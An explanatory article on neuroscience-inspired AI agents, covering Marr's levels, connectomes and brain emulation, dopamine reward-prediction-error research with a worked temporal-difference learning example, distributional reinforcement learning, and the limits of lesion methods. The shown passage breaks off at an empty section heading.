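# Neuroscience-inspired AI agents: building artificial agents on the mechanisms of human cognition

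## What it means to base an agent on the brain

Neuroscience-inspired artificial intelligence, often called NeuroAI, is the practice of building artificial systems on mechanisms found in brains. It ranges from game-playing programs that borrow a single idea about memory to computer models of a fruit fly's whole brain. Human cognition is usually the long-term aim, but the most complete models so far are of worms, flies and young fish. Applying a result about a fly to people requires further evidence.

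An agent here is a system that takes in information, chooses actions and changes its surroundings in pursuit of goals. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* gives the example of a mouse that raids a pantry day after day. A program that plays a video game for points is also an agent, though its world is much smaller.

### The parts of a brain

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends its own. Its signal is a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second. Some neurons in a frog's eye, for example, respond most strongly to a small dark disc moving quickly to and fro, and they spike rapidly for as long as it keeps moving. A synapse is the junction where one neuron's spikes make another neuron more or less likely to spike. When a doctor taps a knee, the leg kicks because neurons that sense the thigh muscle stretching excite,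 across a single synapse, the neurons that make it contract. A brain region is a large group of neurons with its own location and function. People need the hippocampus, for example, to form memories of particular events.

A causal mechanism is a set of parts whose interactions produce a behaviour, so that changing the parts changes the behaviour in a predictable way. Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, takes an example from the physiologist Horace Barlow, who studied frog cells that are excited by a moving disc. A frog that sees the disc turns towards it and snaps, so Barlow suggested that the cells were "bug detectors". The match between what excites the cells and what makes the frog snap is suggestive, but it is only a correlation. The evidence that the cells are part of the mechanism would be much stronger if silencing them stopped the snapping and switching them on made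 the frog snap at nothing.

Artificial neural networks loosely follow the same arrangement. Simple units pass numbers to one another through connections, and training adjusts the strengths of these connections, called weights.

### Marr's three levels

David Marr began as a theorist of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, which he interpreted as a memory for motor skills. The theory disappointed him because, even if it was right, no one could learn from it how to program a mechanical arm. He moved to the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT and came to believe that fully understanding an information-processing device requires explaining it at three levels. He illustrated this with a supermarket cash register.

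The top level is the problem the device solves and why that is the right problem. A cash register adds because addition matches what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, neither the order of the goods nor splitting them into two piles changes the total, and a refund cancels a purchase. Marr points out that these four conditions are enough to define addition. The middle level is a way of representing the numbers and an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the physical implementation. A child doing sums on paper may follow the same algorithm as the cash register, but using different physical materials.

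Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected and that the top one was the most important. He compared trying to explain perception by studying only neurons to trying to explain flight by studying only feathers, because the shape of a wing makes sense only to someone who knows aerodynamics. An aircraft designer can use aerodynamics without copying feathers, and much of the argument over brain-based AI is about which parts of the brain can similarly be left out.

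Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, qualified the scheme that he and Marr had worked out in 1976. He argued for restoring the connections between levels, because insight at one level helps experimenters know what to look for at another. He also added learning and evolution as levels above the original three. He observed that someone who knows how a system learns to recognise objects can reproduce the ability in a machine without knowing what algorithm the system ends up using. This matters to builders because it means an agent can work even if its maker doesn't understand it at any of Marr's levels.

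### Four ways of copying a brain

A builder can borrow from the brain at different levels, and the choice settles what data the project needs.

Learning rules, which specify how experience changes a system, are the easiest part of the brain to transfer to an artificial agent. They belong to Marr's middle level. The standard example is temporal-difference learning, in which the learner keeps predicting future reward and corrects each prediction by comparing it with the next one, without waiting for the reward to arrive. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) traces the method to research on animal conditioning, particularly the finding that a signal can gain value by predicting another signal. If a bell already predicts food and a light then comes to predict the bell, the light acquires value even though food never followed it directly. Behavioural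 experiments were enough to suggest the rule, and recordings from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, later gave it a biological counterpart. A learning rule leaves out nearly everything the animal had before it began to learn. Poggio doubts that superior learning algorithms alone could explain how well animals learn, and credits evolution with supplying a great deal of built-in knowledge.

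Copying the brain's division of labour means giving an agent separate parts that correspond to brain regions and connecting them as the regions seem to be connected. The builder needs evidence about what each region contributes, which comes from patients with brain damage, brain imaging, and recordings and lesions in animals. DeepMind's Atari-playing agent DQN has a modest version of this division, a store of past experiences that it replays while learning, based on a theory of how the hippocampus and neocortex share the work of memory. This approach specifies little about how each part works inside. A programmer can label an ordinary database "hippocampus", but the label alone is no reason to expect the database to fail, forget or generalise as a hippocampus does.

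Copying the brain's wiring starts from Marr's bottom level and needs a connectome, a map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses between them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how laboratories make one. They preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, image the slices with an electron microscope, trace the neurons with software and have people correct the errors. The cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Complete maps still exist only for small animals, such as the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons compared with a human's 86 billion or so. The largest dense map from a mouse covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses.

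The map also lacks information that a working model needs. Electron microscopy reveals little about the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts or how readily a neuron fires, so modellers must infer those properties or fit them to recordings of live animals. Most models still omit neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits respond. Even a complete diagram would not by itself explain how the brain works. In The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, the neuroscientist Dean Buonomano notes that every connection in ChatGPT is on record, but this has not produced an immediate or deep understanding of how it works.

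The remaining option is to train a network until its output matches recorded brain activity. This approach doesn't commit to any of Marr's levels. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) describes one such model of mouse visual cortex, trained on calcium imaging, a technique that makes active neurons glow under a microscope. The same article discusses Centaur, a similar model trained on human choices in many psychology experiments instead of on neural recordings. Fitting a network to the brain requires many recordings, and the available ones are incomplete. Calcium imaging can now record about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but it is too slow to detect individual spikes in many kinds of neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues found no animal in which anyone had recorded more than 90 per cent of the brain's neurons individually and at the same time.

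A model can fit brain data without sharing the brain's mechanisms. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* warns that modern networks represent so many features of their input at once that they can predict brain activity for reasons that have little to do with shared mechanisms. Another article in The Transmitter reports that models of this sort predict familiar data well but fail on data from a new laboratory. In *A Rubric for Human-like Agents and NeuroAI*, Momennejad (2022) describes image-recognition networks that predicted the responses of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex but misclassified pictures after changes too slight for a person to notice. Momennejad concludes that success at resembling the brain, behaving like a human or solving an engineering problem does not guarantee success at the other two.

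### Simulation and emulation

Two systems can behave alike for different reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation, using definitions that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out in 2008. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but may not reproduce the internal processes that caused them. An emulation matches the outputs by running the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

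Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. It could pick up the writer's style and opinions and pass for the author on familiar subjects. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect the diary model to fail in other unfamiliar situations, but this is an empirical prediction that may depend on how good the model is. Their point about the memory is firmer, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, and even a better model couldn't recover information missing from the diary.

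Whether a model counts as an emulation depends on the chosen level of detail. A model that reproduces every spike but ignores the chemistry inside each cell may count as an emulation at the level of spikes and a simulation at the finer level of chemistry. State of Brain Emulation Report 2025's *Research Report* (2025) lists the project's minimum conditions for calling a model a brain emulation. The model must include approximately all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, distinguish types of cell, and run on the timescale of spikes. Its neurons may be simple "point neurons", which ignore the cell's shape. A model that meets these conditions is only a candidate, and how closely it matches the living brain is measured separately.

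By this standard, only the wiring approach aims at emulation. An agent with a borrowed learning rule can still behave as it does for the same reason as the animal, at the level of the algorithm. Marr had a way to test for this, since different algorithms for the same task tend to fail in different ways when pushed to their limits or given too little information. He and Poggio wrote two programs for judging depth from a pair of images, both based on the same theory of the problem. Experiments on human perception ruled out the first as the brain's method and favoured the second.

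### How the field got here

Brain science and computing have exchanged ideas since before AI existed. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logical gate, and theirs was the only paper John von Neumann cited in his 1945 design for the modern computer. In the 1950s Frank Rosenblatt turned the idea into a machine that learned. The original framework was productive even though it was poor biology, which the historian Matthew Cobb calls "complete rubbish" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the visual cortex was biologically sounder, and Kunihiko Fukushima and later Yann LeCun used it to develop convolutional networks, which apply the same small feature detector across a whole image.

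For much of this period most AI researchers instead wrote programs that manipulated symbols according to explicit rules, partly on the theory that human thought does the same. The most ambitious were cognitive architectures such as Soar and ACT-R, general designs for a mind in which if-then rules act on the contents of a working memory. These also copied a division of labour, but one that came mainly from psychology. In the 1980s a group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists revived the alternative, in which many simple units work in parallel and learn from error. Deep learning grew out of their work. Not all brain scientists welcomed it, and as late as May 2012 Poggio thought deep networks were "likely to be just a distraction".

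By 2017 deep learning was the dominant approach in AI, and Hassabis and three colleagues at DeepMind were worried that AI and neuroscience had drifted apart. They argued that neuroscience could suggest new algorithms and also support existing ones, since finding a known algorithm at work in the brain is a reason to keep working on it. They drew only on Marr's top two levels, the computational and the algorithmic. They treated biological plausibility as "a guide, not a strict requirement", and contrasted their approach with the Blue Brain Project, which from 2005 tried to build a rodent brain in circuit-level detail. A companion article to the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 (2025) credits Blue Brain with useful tools and data but says that several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected.

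Two years later, Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) made the best-known case against all such borrowing. Over 70 years of AI research, he argued, researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge into systems, which helped at first. Progress then stalled, and the breakthroughs came from search and learning, general methods that improve as computation gets cheaper. In 1997, a program relying on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern two decades later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

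How far Sutton's argument counts against brain-based agents depends on what they borrow from the brain. He objects to "building in how we think we think", which is a fair description of a hand-made cognitive architecture but not of a learning rule. Sutton helped develop temporal-difference learning, which has roots in animal conditioning, and learning is one of the two methods his essay recommends. He also includes convolution, which was inspired by the visual cortex, among the few ideas that survived in computer vision. His argument applies much more strongly to a hand-designed set of brain-like modules, because someone has to show that the modules still help once a plain network gets more data and computation.

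The leading AI systems of late 2026 are large language models, whose design draws little on recent neuroscience. They use the transformer, a network design from 2017. Its central operation, attention, weighs how strongly each word in a text bears on the others. Researchers dispute whether this idea came from the brain. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, count it among the ideas that AI took from neuroscience, because the cortex must also give its resources selectively to what is relevant. Buonomano argues that the resemblance is mostly in the name, because the operation scores relationships between words without the expectation or voluntary control that neuroscientists mean by attention, and relies on a kind of multiplication that neurons could perform only awkwardly. This objection is persuasive about the mechanism but does not rule out a looser inspiration. Neuroscience's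 limited recent influence is less disputed. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) finds that fewer new ideas are coming from brain science while developers compete on computing power and data, and *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (2026) attributes the transformer's dominance to how well it scales on existing hardware.

Zador and colleagues accept that scaling may well continue to produce gains. They argue for returning to the brain because today's systems still handle the physical world poorly, mostly stop learning once training ends, and use far more energy and data than animals do. They also think neuroscience has more to offer now than when Hubel and Wiesel recorded from one cell at a time. Experimenters can now record from thousands of neurons at once. They can also use optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, to switch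 a particular type of cell on or off and watch what the animal does.

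## Finding a mechanism that causes behaviour and writing it as an algorithm

Before borrowing a mechanism from the brain, a builder needs evidence that it produces the behaviour and a description precise enough to run on a computer. Getting both usually takes five steps. Researchers record neurons while an animal performs a task, then propose a computation that could explain the activity. They look for a situation in which this computation and competing explanations lead to different predictions. They activate, silence or damage neurons in the circuit in that situation to see which prediction holds. Finally, they write the computation as an update rule, a formula for how the system's stored quantities change after each event.

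The steps don't always happen in this order. In the best-studied case, dopamine, computer scientists had the update rule in the 1980s. Neuroscientists matched it to recordings in the 1990s, but didn't test it directly with precisely timed stimulation until 2013.

### Why recordings are not enough

Recordings alone could not show that Barlow's "bug detector" cells make a frog snap. Two kinds of perturbation give stronger evidence. In a test of necessity, experimenters silence the neurons and see whether the behaviour disappears. In a test of sufficiency, they activate neurons that would normally be quiet at that moment and see whether the behaviour appears.

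Silencing neurons and activating them artificially can both mislead. Cutting the nerves to a rat's legs stops it pressing levers, but the decision to press does not happen in the legs. Silencing neurons may also leave a behaviour they normally produce unchanged, because another circuit takes over. Artificial activation can be stronger than any natural activity, and neurons that are sufficient for a behaviour are sufficient only when the rest of the brain is working. Timing helps with some of these problems, since an effect is harder to explain away if it appears only when the perturbation comes at the moment the theory specifies. Engineers reason in the same way when they remove a component from a finished agent, as do fly researchers who use light to check a simulated brain's predictions.

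### Dopamine and the prediction of reward

Most of the dopamine neurons involved in reward sit in two small areas of the midbrain and send fibres to regions that control motivation and action. Early evidence tied them loosely to learning. Rats will press a bar to stimulate these pathways through an electrode, often choosing this over food, and animals on dopamine-blocking drugs learn more slowly to press a bar for a food pellet. But *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, a 2025 review, points out that early experiments could not target particular cells or pathways, and that drugs act over long periods. These experiments could not show what a brief burst of firing does.

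Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, brought together recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey received a drop of juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days of training, they no longer responded to the juice and fired when the light came on instead. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped below its normal rate just when the juice should have arrived.

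Juice that the monkey fully expected produced no burst, so Schultz and colleagues proposed that these neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it predicted, rather than reward itself. Psychologists had already built theories of learning around this difference, called a prediction error. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule of 1972, an animal learns about a cue only to the extent that the outcome is surprising. That rule treats each trial as a single event, so it cannot explain why the burst moves from one moment to another within a trial. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, extends the rule to account for time within a trial.

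The agent passes through a series of states, such as "the light is on". It stores a value V for each state, its estimate of all the reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less. The true value is the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where each r is the reward at one step and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly future rewards lose weight. It follows that the value of a state should equal, on average, the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. The temporal-difference error measures how far the agent's estimates are from meeting this condition:

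δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the agent is leaving, s′ is the state it enters, r is the reward it receives on the way, and δ (delta) is the error. A positive δ means things turned out better than predicted. The agent then corrects its estimate for the state it left by replacing V(s) with V(s) + αδ, where the learning rate α scales the correction.

An example shows how the error moves. Suppose a light comes on, a pause follows, and then a drop of juice worth 1 arrives and the trial ends. All values start at 0. To keep the sums simple, let γ be 1 and α be 0.5. The light comes at unpredictable times, so the waiting period before it keeps a value of 0.

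On the first trial, the estimates don't change until the juice arrives. The error is then 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of the pause rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the second trial, when the light ends and the pause begins, the agent moves from a state worth 0 to one worth 0.5. The error is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and the value of the light rises to 0.25. The juice now produces an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which raises the value of the pause to 0.75. On the third trial, the light produces an error for the first time, because the agent moves from waiting, worth 0, to a state worth 0.25.

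| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the pause begins | Error when the juice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.6875 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

By the tenth trial the error at the light is about 0.98. The errors in each row add up to 1 because the agent never learns to predict when the light will come, and the error can only move to an earlier moment. If the juice does not arrive on the sixth trial, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 0.97 = −0.97, which corresponds to the drop in firing in the monkeys.

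The model of Schultz and colleagues works in the same way but divides the time after the light into many small steps, each with its own adjustable weight. These steps are a modelling convenience, and they acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain tracks the time since a cue. They also showed how the error could guide action. A rat that reaches a dead end in a maze must work out which earlier turn was the mistake. If it has learned a value for each position, a bad turn produces a negative error before the rat reaches the dead end. Programs trained with temporal-difference learning later played backgammon and chess at master level, so the rule is useful to engineers whether or not brains use it.

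The match to the monkey data was close but incomplete. Only 55 to 80 per cent of the recorded dopamine neurons showed these responses, and few responded to cues for something unpleasant, such as a puff of air. *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward* (Hollerman and Schultz, 1998) followed the signal while monkeys learned which pictures led to juice, and again found that it tracked the prediction error, but this evidence, like the earlier results, was only correlational.

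### Adding an error with light

Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, tested the theory with an effect called blocking. If a rat has learned that a sound predicts sugar water, and a light then comes on together with the sound, the rat learns little about the light, even though sugar water always follows. According to prediction-error theories, this happens because the sound already predicts the sugar water, leaving no error to learn from. The theories also imply that artificially triggering a burst of dopamine firing when the sugar water arrives should make the rat learn about the light. If the burst were only a by-product of learning, adding one should make no difference.

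The rats carried a light-sensitive protein in their dopamine neurons and an optical fibre above those neurons. They had 14 or 15 sessions with the sound and the sugar, then four days with the sound and the light together. On those four days, a laser stimulated the neurons for one second with each delivery of sugar. One control group received the same laser pulses but lacked the protein. Another had the protein but received the pulses between trials. The next day, all the rats saw the light without the sound, sugar or laser, and Steinberg and colleagues measured how long they kept their heads in the sugar port.

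The rats that had received stimulation with the sugar spent clearly more time in the port than either control group when the light was first presented, but the difference was only a trend when averaged over all three presentations (p = 0.055). The result is in the predicted direction and depends on the timing of the laser, but the evidence comes largely from one trial per rat.

A second set of experiments produced larger effects. After training rats to expect sugar, Steinberg and colleagues replaced it with water or withheld it. Rats normally stop visiting the port quickly, supposedly because the dip in dopamine firing acts as a negative error. Rats whose dopamine neurons the laser activated when the sugar was missing kept visiting more than the controls did, and some of the difference remained a day later without the laser. They still visited less than before, perhaps because the stimulation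 did not fully cancel the dip. To check whether the laser had simply made the sugar more attractive, Steinberg and colleagues paired the laser with one of two flavours that the rats liked equally. The rats showed no preference for that flavour afterwards.

This is evidence of sufficiency in rats. The 2019 review *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes a related result in monkeys, which came to prefer a picture followed by juice and dopamine stimulation over one followed by juice alone. *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning* (Seitz, Hoang and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence of necessity. Animals received a reward followed by a cue, an order that normally teaches them something about the cue. Silencing their dopamine neurons at the transition from reward to cue abolished this learning.

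### An idea from AI returns to the brain

The standard temporal-difference rule learns only the average future reward. An agent that always receives 5 drops of juice and one that receives either 0 or 10 with equal probability would learn the same value. In the 2010s, AI researchers developed distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how likely each possible reward is. This method sometimes more than doubled the performance of deep learning systems. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) looked for the same method in the brain.

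The rule needs only one change, which is that the agent keeps many predictions side by side and gives each its own balance between positive and negative errors. If the reward is 0 or 10 drops with equal chances, a prediction that weighs both kinds of error equally settles at 5. One that gives positive errors three times the weight of negative ones settles at 7.5, because there a positive error of 2.5, weighted three times, offsets a negative error of 7.5. With the weights reversed, the prediction settles at 2.5. A large set of such predictions describes the whole distribution of rewards. If 6 drops then arrive, the error is positive for the predictions at 2.5 and 5 but negative for the one at 7.5.

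Dabney and colleagues found that disagreement, which the standard theory does not predict, in recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of liquid at random. At 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 dopamine neurons fired significantly above their normal rate and 10 fired significantly below it. To check whether this was noise, they split the trials in two and estimated, in each half, the amount at which each cell's response changed from negative to positive. The two estimates agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.58). Cells that responded more steeply to positive errors also tended to change sign at larger amounts, as the distributional theory requires. In a second task, a smell signalled a 50 per cent chance of reward. Of 31 cells, 10 responded to it significantly more like they did to a signal of near-certain reward, and 9 significantly more like they did to a signal of unlikely reward,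 whereas chance would produce about 3 such cells in total.

Most of the recordings came from different sessions, and few mice had enough cells to analyse individually, although the pattern also appeared in the mouse with the most cells. The evidence is correlational, and the study did not perturb the optimistic or pessimistic cells separately to see whether mice then learned a different distribution. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports that the distributional theory also fits neurons in monkey frontal cortex better than the standard theory does. It needed a different measure of optimism because many cortical neurons increase their firing even for the least valuable cues.

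Researchers have since used the idea in models of behaviour. *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning*, published in September 2026, gives simulated agents a distributional learning rule and reproduces known results on gambling, risky choice and social coordination. Neuroscientists learned what to look for in the brain from an AI method, and their findings are now a reason to build that method into models of cognition.

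### A rival account

Steinberg's experiments showed that dopamine bursts can cause learning, but other computations could also produce such bursts. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) proposed that dopamine helps animals work out what causes rewards. In their account, an animal that gets a reward checks its memory for events that came before it more often than chance would explain. It then uses Bayes' rule to work out how often each event is followed by the reward. Suppose a light precedes 90 per cent of juice drops. If lights and drops are equally common, 90 per cent of lights are followed by juice, but if lights are ten times as common, only 9 per cent are. On this theory, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn its causes.

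The new algorithm also reproduces blocking and unblocking, so those effects can't be used to tell which theory is right. Jeong and colleagues devised eleven tests for which the two theories predict different results. They measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, where support for the prediction-error theory had been strongest.

In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random intervals averaging 12 seconds. If dopamine signals a prediction error, the dopamine response should be largest at the start, when the sugar is a complete surprise, and shrink slightly as the mice learn to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the response grew in every animal. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so a growing taste for sugar doesn't explain the increase.

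Another test lengthened the delay between a sound and the sugar from 3 seconds to 9. With a discount factor below 1, the longer delay should make the sound less valuable and reduce the dopamine response to it. The mice adjusted their licking to the new delay, but their dopamine response to the sound did not change significantly.

Jeong and colleagues also looked for the backward movement shown in the middle column of the table above, where the error moves from the juice through the pause to the light, but they didn't find it. A study by Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues in the same year did report such a gradual shift, so the evidence conflicts. Stronger evidence against standard temporal-difference learning came from an experiment in which mice were trained on a sequence of one cue, a second cue and then sugar, while a laser suppressed their dopamine neurons from the second cue until the sugar.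 Every mouse learned the task, but standard temporal-difference learning, simulated with suppression of that strength, learned nothing.

Jeong and colleagues concede a limit to these tests. A temporal-difference model needs a list of states, and nobody knows which states a mouse's brain uses, so someone could probably find a list that fits the results. They regard this freedom as a weakness of the theory, since a theory that can fit any result can't be tested. The criticism is fair, but the same freedom means that their experiments count more against the usual choice of states than against every possible version of the rule.

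Other evidence suggests that the dopamine signal may not be about value at all. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, stimulated dopamine neurons while rats were learning that one event followed another, with or without reward. The rats learned the connections, but the cues did not become valuable. If dopamine carried the δ of the equation above, stimulation should have added value to the cue directly. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information* (2025) reviews the case for prediction errors about more than value.

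Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, consider the similarity between dopamine signals and reward prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, and clearest in the pathway to the nucleus accumbens. Some exceptions require only adjustments to the theory. For example, dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which the original theory does not predict, but the temporal-difference rule can produce this rise if value increases more and more steeply near the goal. They think other findings cannot be reconciled with the theory, particularly that dopamine contributes to learning when there is no reward. They expect the field either to improve the temporal-difference account considerably or to abandon it. One candidate keeps the idea of an error but extends it to other features of the world, such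 as which reward arrives and which event follows which. Costa has published evidence for this view, so the review is not entirely neutral, but the view does account for the results of both Steinberg and Sharpe.

The dispute matters to builders mainly if they claim that their agent learns as an animal does. The temporal-difference rule is a useful algorithm, and its main signal resembles dopamine activity under many conditions. Researchers have not settled whether an agent that uses the rule shares the animal's mechanism.

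### Testing mechanisms in people

Optogenetics requires altering neurons genetically and putting light into the brain, so researchers who study healthy people need other methods. Their work on how people stop an action shows how weaker tools can be combined. In a stop-signal task, a person presses a button as quickly as possible but must hold back if a signal sounds. Brain imaging linked successful stopping to the right inferior frontal gyrus, part of the frontal lobe. This imaging measures changes in blood oxygen, so it can show only a correlation.

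Studies of patients with brain damage can test whether this area is necessary for stopping. Adam Aron and colleagues reported in 2003 that patients with more damage to it took longer to stop. However, injuries are rarely confined to one region, and the brain may reorganise afterwards. Magnetic stimulation through the scalp partly avoids both problems, because it disrupts a small area briefly and each volunteer can serve as their own control. In 2006 Christopher Chambers and colleagues found that stimulating this area made people worse at stopping. Aron and Russell Poldrack also proposed that the area's signal takes a short route to deeper structures, so it arrives in time to stop a movement that is already under way.

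Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues (2006) gave volunteers either a drug that raises dopamine levels or one that blocks dopamine's effects. Those given the first drug were better at choosing the option that won money. In 2016, Kenneth Kishida and colleagues measured dopamine directly in 17 people with Parkinson's disease who were having electrodes implanted as treatment. While the patients played an investment game, their dopamine levels followed a mixture of two errors, one about what they had won and one about what they would have won with a different bet. Such direct measurements in humans are rare, but Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, so healthy brains may differ.

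Another approach, which needs no access to the brain, is to write several artificial agents, each based on a different theory of how people solve a task, and see which agent's choices best match those of real people. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into three parts. A task model describes the choices and rewards. An agent model describes how the person might learn and decide. A data model allows for slips, in which someone means to choose one option but picks the other. The researcher then calculates how probable the person's actual choices are under each agent.

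Suppose someone picks the left of two slot machines four times, winning three times and then losing, and picks it again. One agent repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss. A second learns from prediction errors, with a starting value of 0.5 for each machine and a learning rate of 0.2. After three wins, it values the left machine at 0.744. The loss lowers this to about 0.6, which is still above 0.5, so it picks the left machine again. If both agents choose the other machine by mistake 10 per cent of the time, each gives the first three repetitions a probability of 0.9. The last repetition has a probability of 0.9 under the error learner and 0.1 under the switcher, so this choice favours the error learner by nine to one. In practice, researchers multiply such probabilities over hundreds of choices, usually by adding their logarithms, and adjust settings such as the learning rate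 so that each agent fits the choices as closely as possible.

Before trusting the best-fitting agent, researchers run recovery simulations. They generate choices from an agent whose design and settings they know, then check that the method identifies both. Without this step, they might not realise that an agent fits well only because the task cannot distinguish it from the other candidates. Some theories still cannot be separated this way because they make identical predictions. Ostwald and colleagues prove that in a simple two-option learning task, an ideal Bayesian learner makes exactly the same choices as a Rescorla–Wagner learner whose learning rate changes over time. No number of choices in that task could separate the two, so a researcher would need a different task or evidence from the brain.

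### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

How well these methods work on brains is hard to judge because nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried them on a system that people do understand, the 1970s MOS 6502 chip used in the Apple I. They simulated its roughly 3,500 transistors and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

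Jonas and Kording disabled the processor's transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped one game but not the others. A researcher who saw this result in a brain might have concluded that the cells were specific to Donkey Kong. In fact the transistors performed basic operations, such as parts of addition, that only one game needed at that stage. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although they had no direct role in controlling brightness. Other methods picked up real features, including the chip's clock signal, but none revealed how the processor is organised. The lesion results are the most worrying for people building agents, because each one correctly identifies a transistor that a game needs but suggests the wrong function for it.

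Jonas and Kording anticipated the objection that brains differ from processors because they work in parallel, have neurons with far more inputs than transistors, and evolved rather than being engineered. They accepted these differences but argued that methods meant for complex systems should reveal something useful about a simple one. John Krakauer and colleagues focused instead on behaviour, arguing in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017) that researchers should analyse a behaviour carefully before looking for its causes in circuits. "Playing Donkey Kong" is a poor description of what a chip does, which limits what researchers can learn from lesions that disrupt the game.

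Better perturbations may also help. In 2022 Kayson Fakhar and Claus Hilgetag damaged every part of a small neural network that played an arcade game. Removing parts one at a time gave a biased picture of what each contributed, and removing them in many combinations corrected much of the bias. Removing parts in many combinations would be difficult in a brain, where the number of possible combinations is enormous.

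The dopamine research avoided much of the problem by starting from an exact computation. Steinberg and colleagues used a theory to predict when a burst should matter, and gave a control group the same bursts at the wrong time. The dispute with Jeong and colleagues shows that starting this way doesn't guarantee finding the right computation, but it made the disagreement specific enough to test.

### What counts as a cause

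Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell argue that neuroscientists work with too narrow an idea of causation. According to The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience*, they object to treating behaviour as a chain of events in which one set of neurons triggers the next. Stimulating part of a rodent's amygdala can make the animal freeze, but only because of how the rest of its brain is set up. Potter and Mitchell draw on neuroscientist Peter Tse's idea of criterial causes, the conditions that determine whether a neuron will fire in response to its inputs, such as its synaptic strengths and firing threshold.

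They add two further kinds of cause. Historical causes are the past events, including evolution and learning, that set those conditions. Semantic causes concern what a pattern of activity means to the animal. If a tone first predicts a reward and later a punishment, an animal will learn to avoid what it used to approach, even though its auditory cortex still sends the same signals in response to the tone. Mitchell defines the meaning of a pattern as its effects on the rest of the system, which researchers can measure. A critic could then ask what the word "meaning" adds to a complete description of the mechanism.

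The philosopher Aliya Rumana agrees that triggers get too much attention but thinks Potter and Mitchell exaggerate the problem. She argues that researchers seldom alter a neuron's criteria directly, but already routinely learn about them by changing the task and watching how the neuron responds. She also argues that researchers have to find the trigger first. In the research on stopping, imaging identified a region, and only then could researchers ask which of its connections let it cancel a movement.

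The temporal-difference rule already includes causes of the kind Potter and Mitchell want. The same drop of juice produces a large error in an untrained agent and almost none in a trained one, because V(s) depends on earlier trials. An agent that copied only the burst, without the learned values that determine when it occurs, would not learn the way the rule describes. But the rule leaves out other conditions. Schultz and colleagues warned in 1997 that a single error signal does not specify which kind of reward was better than expected, so an agent that relied on it alone might learn to approach food when it was thirsty.

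## Building agents from the parts of human cognition

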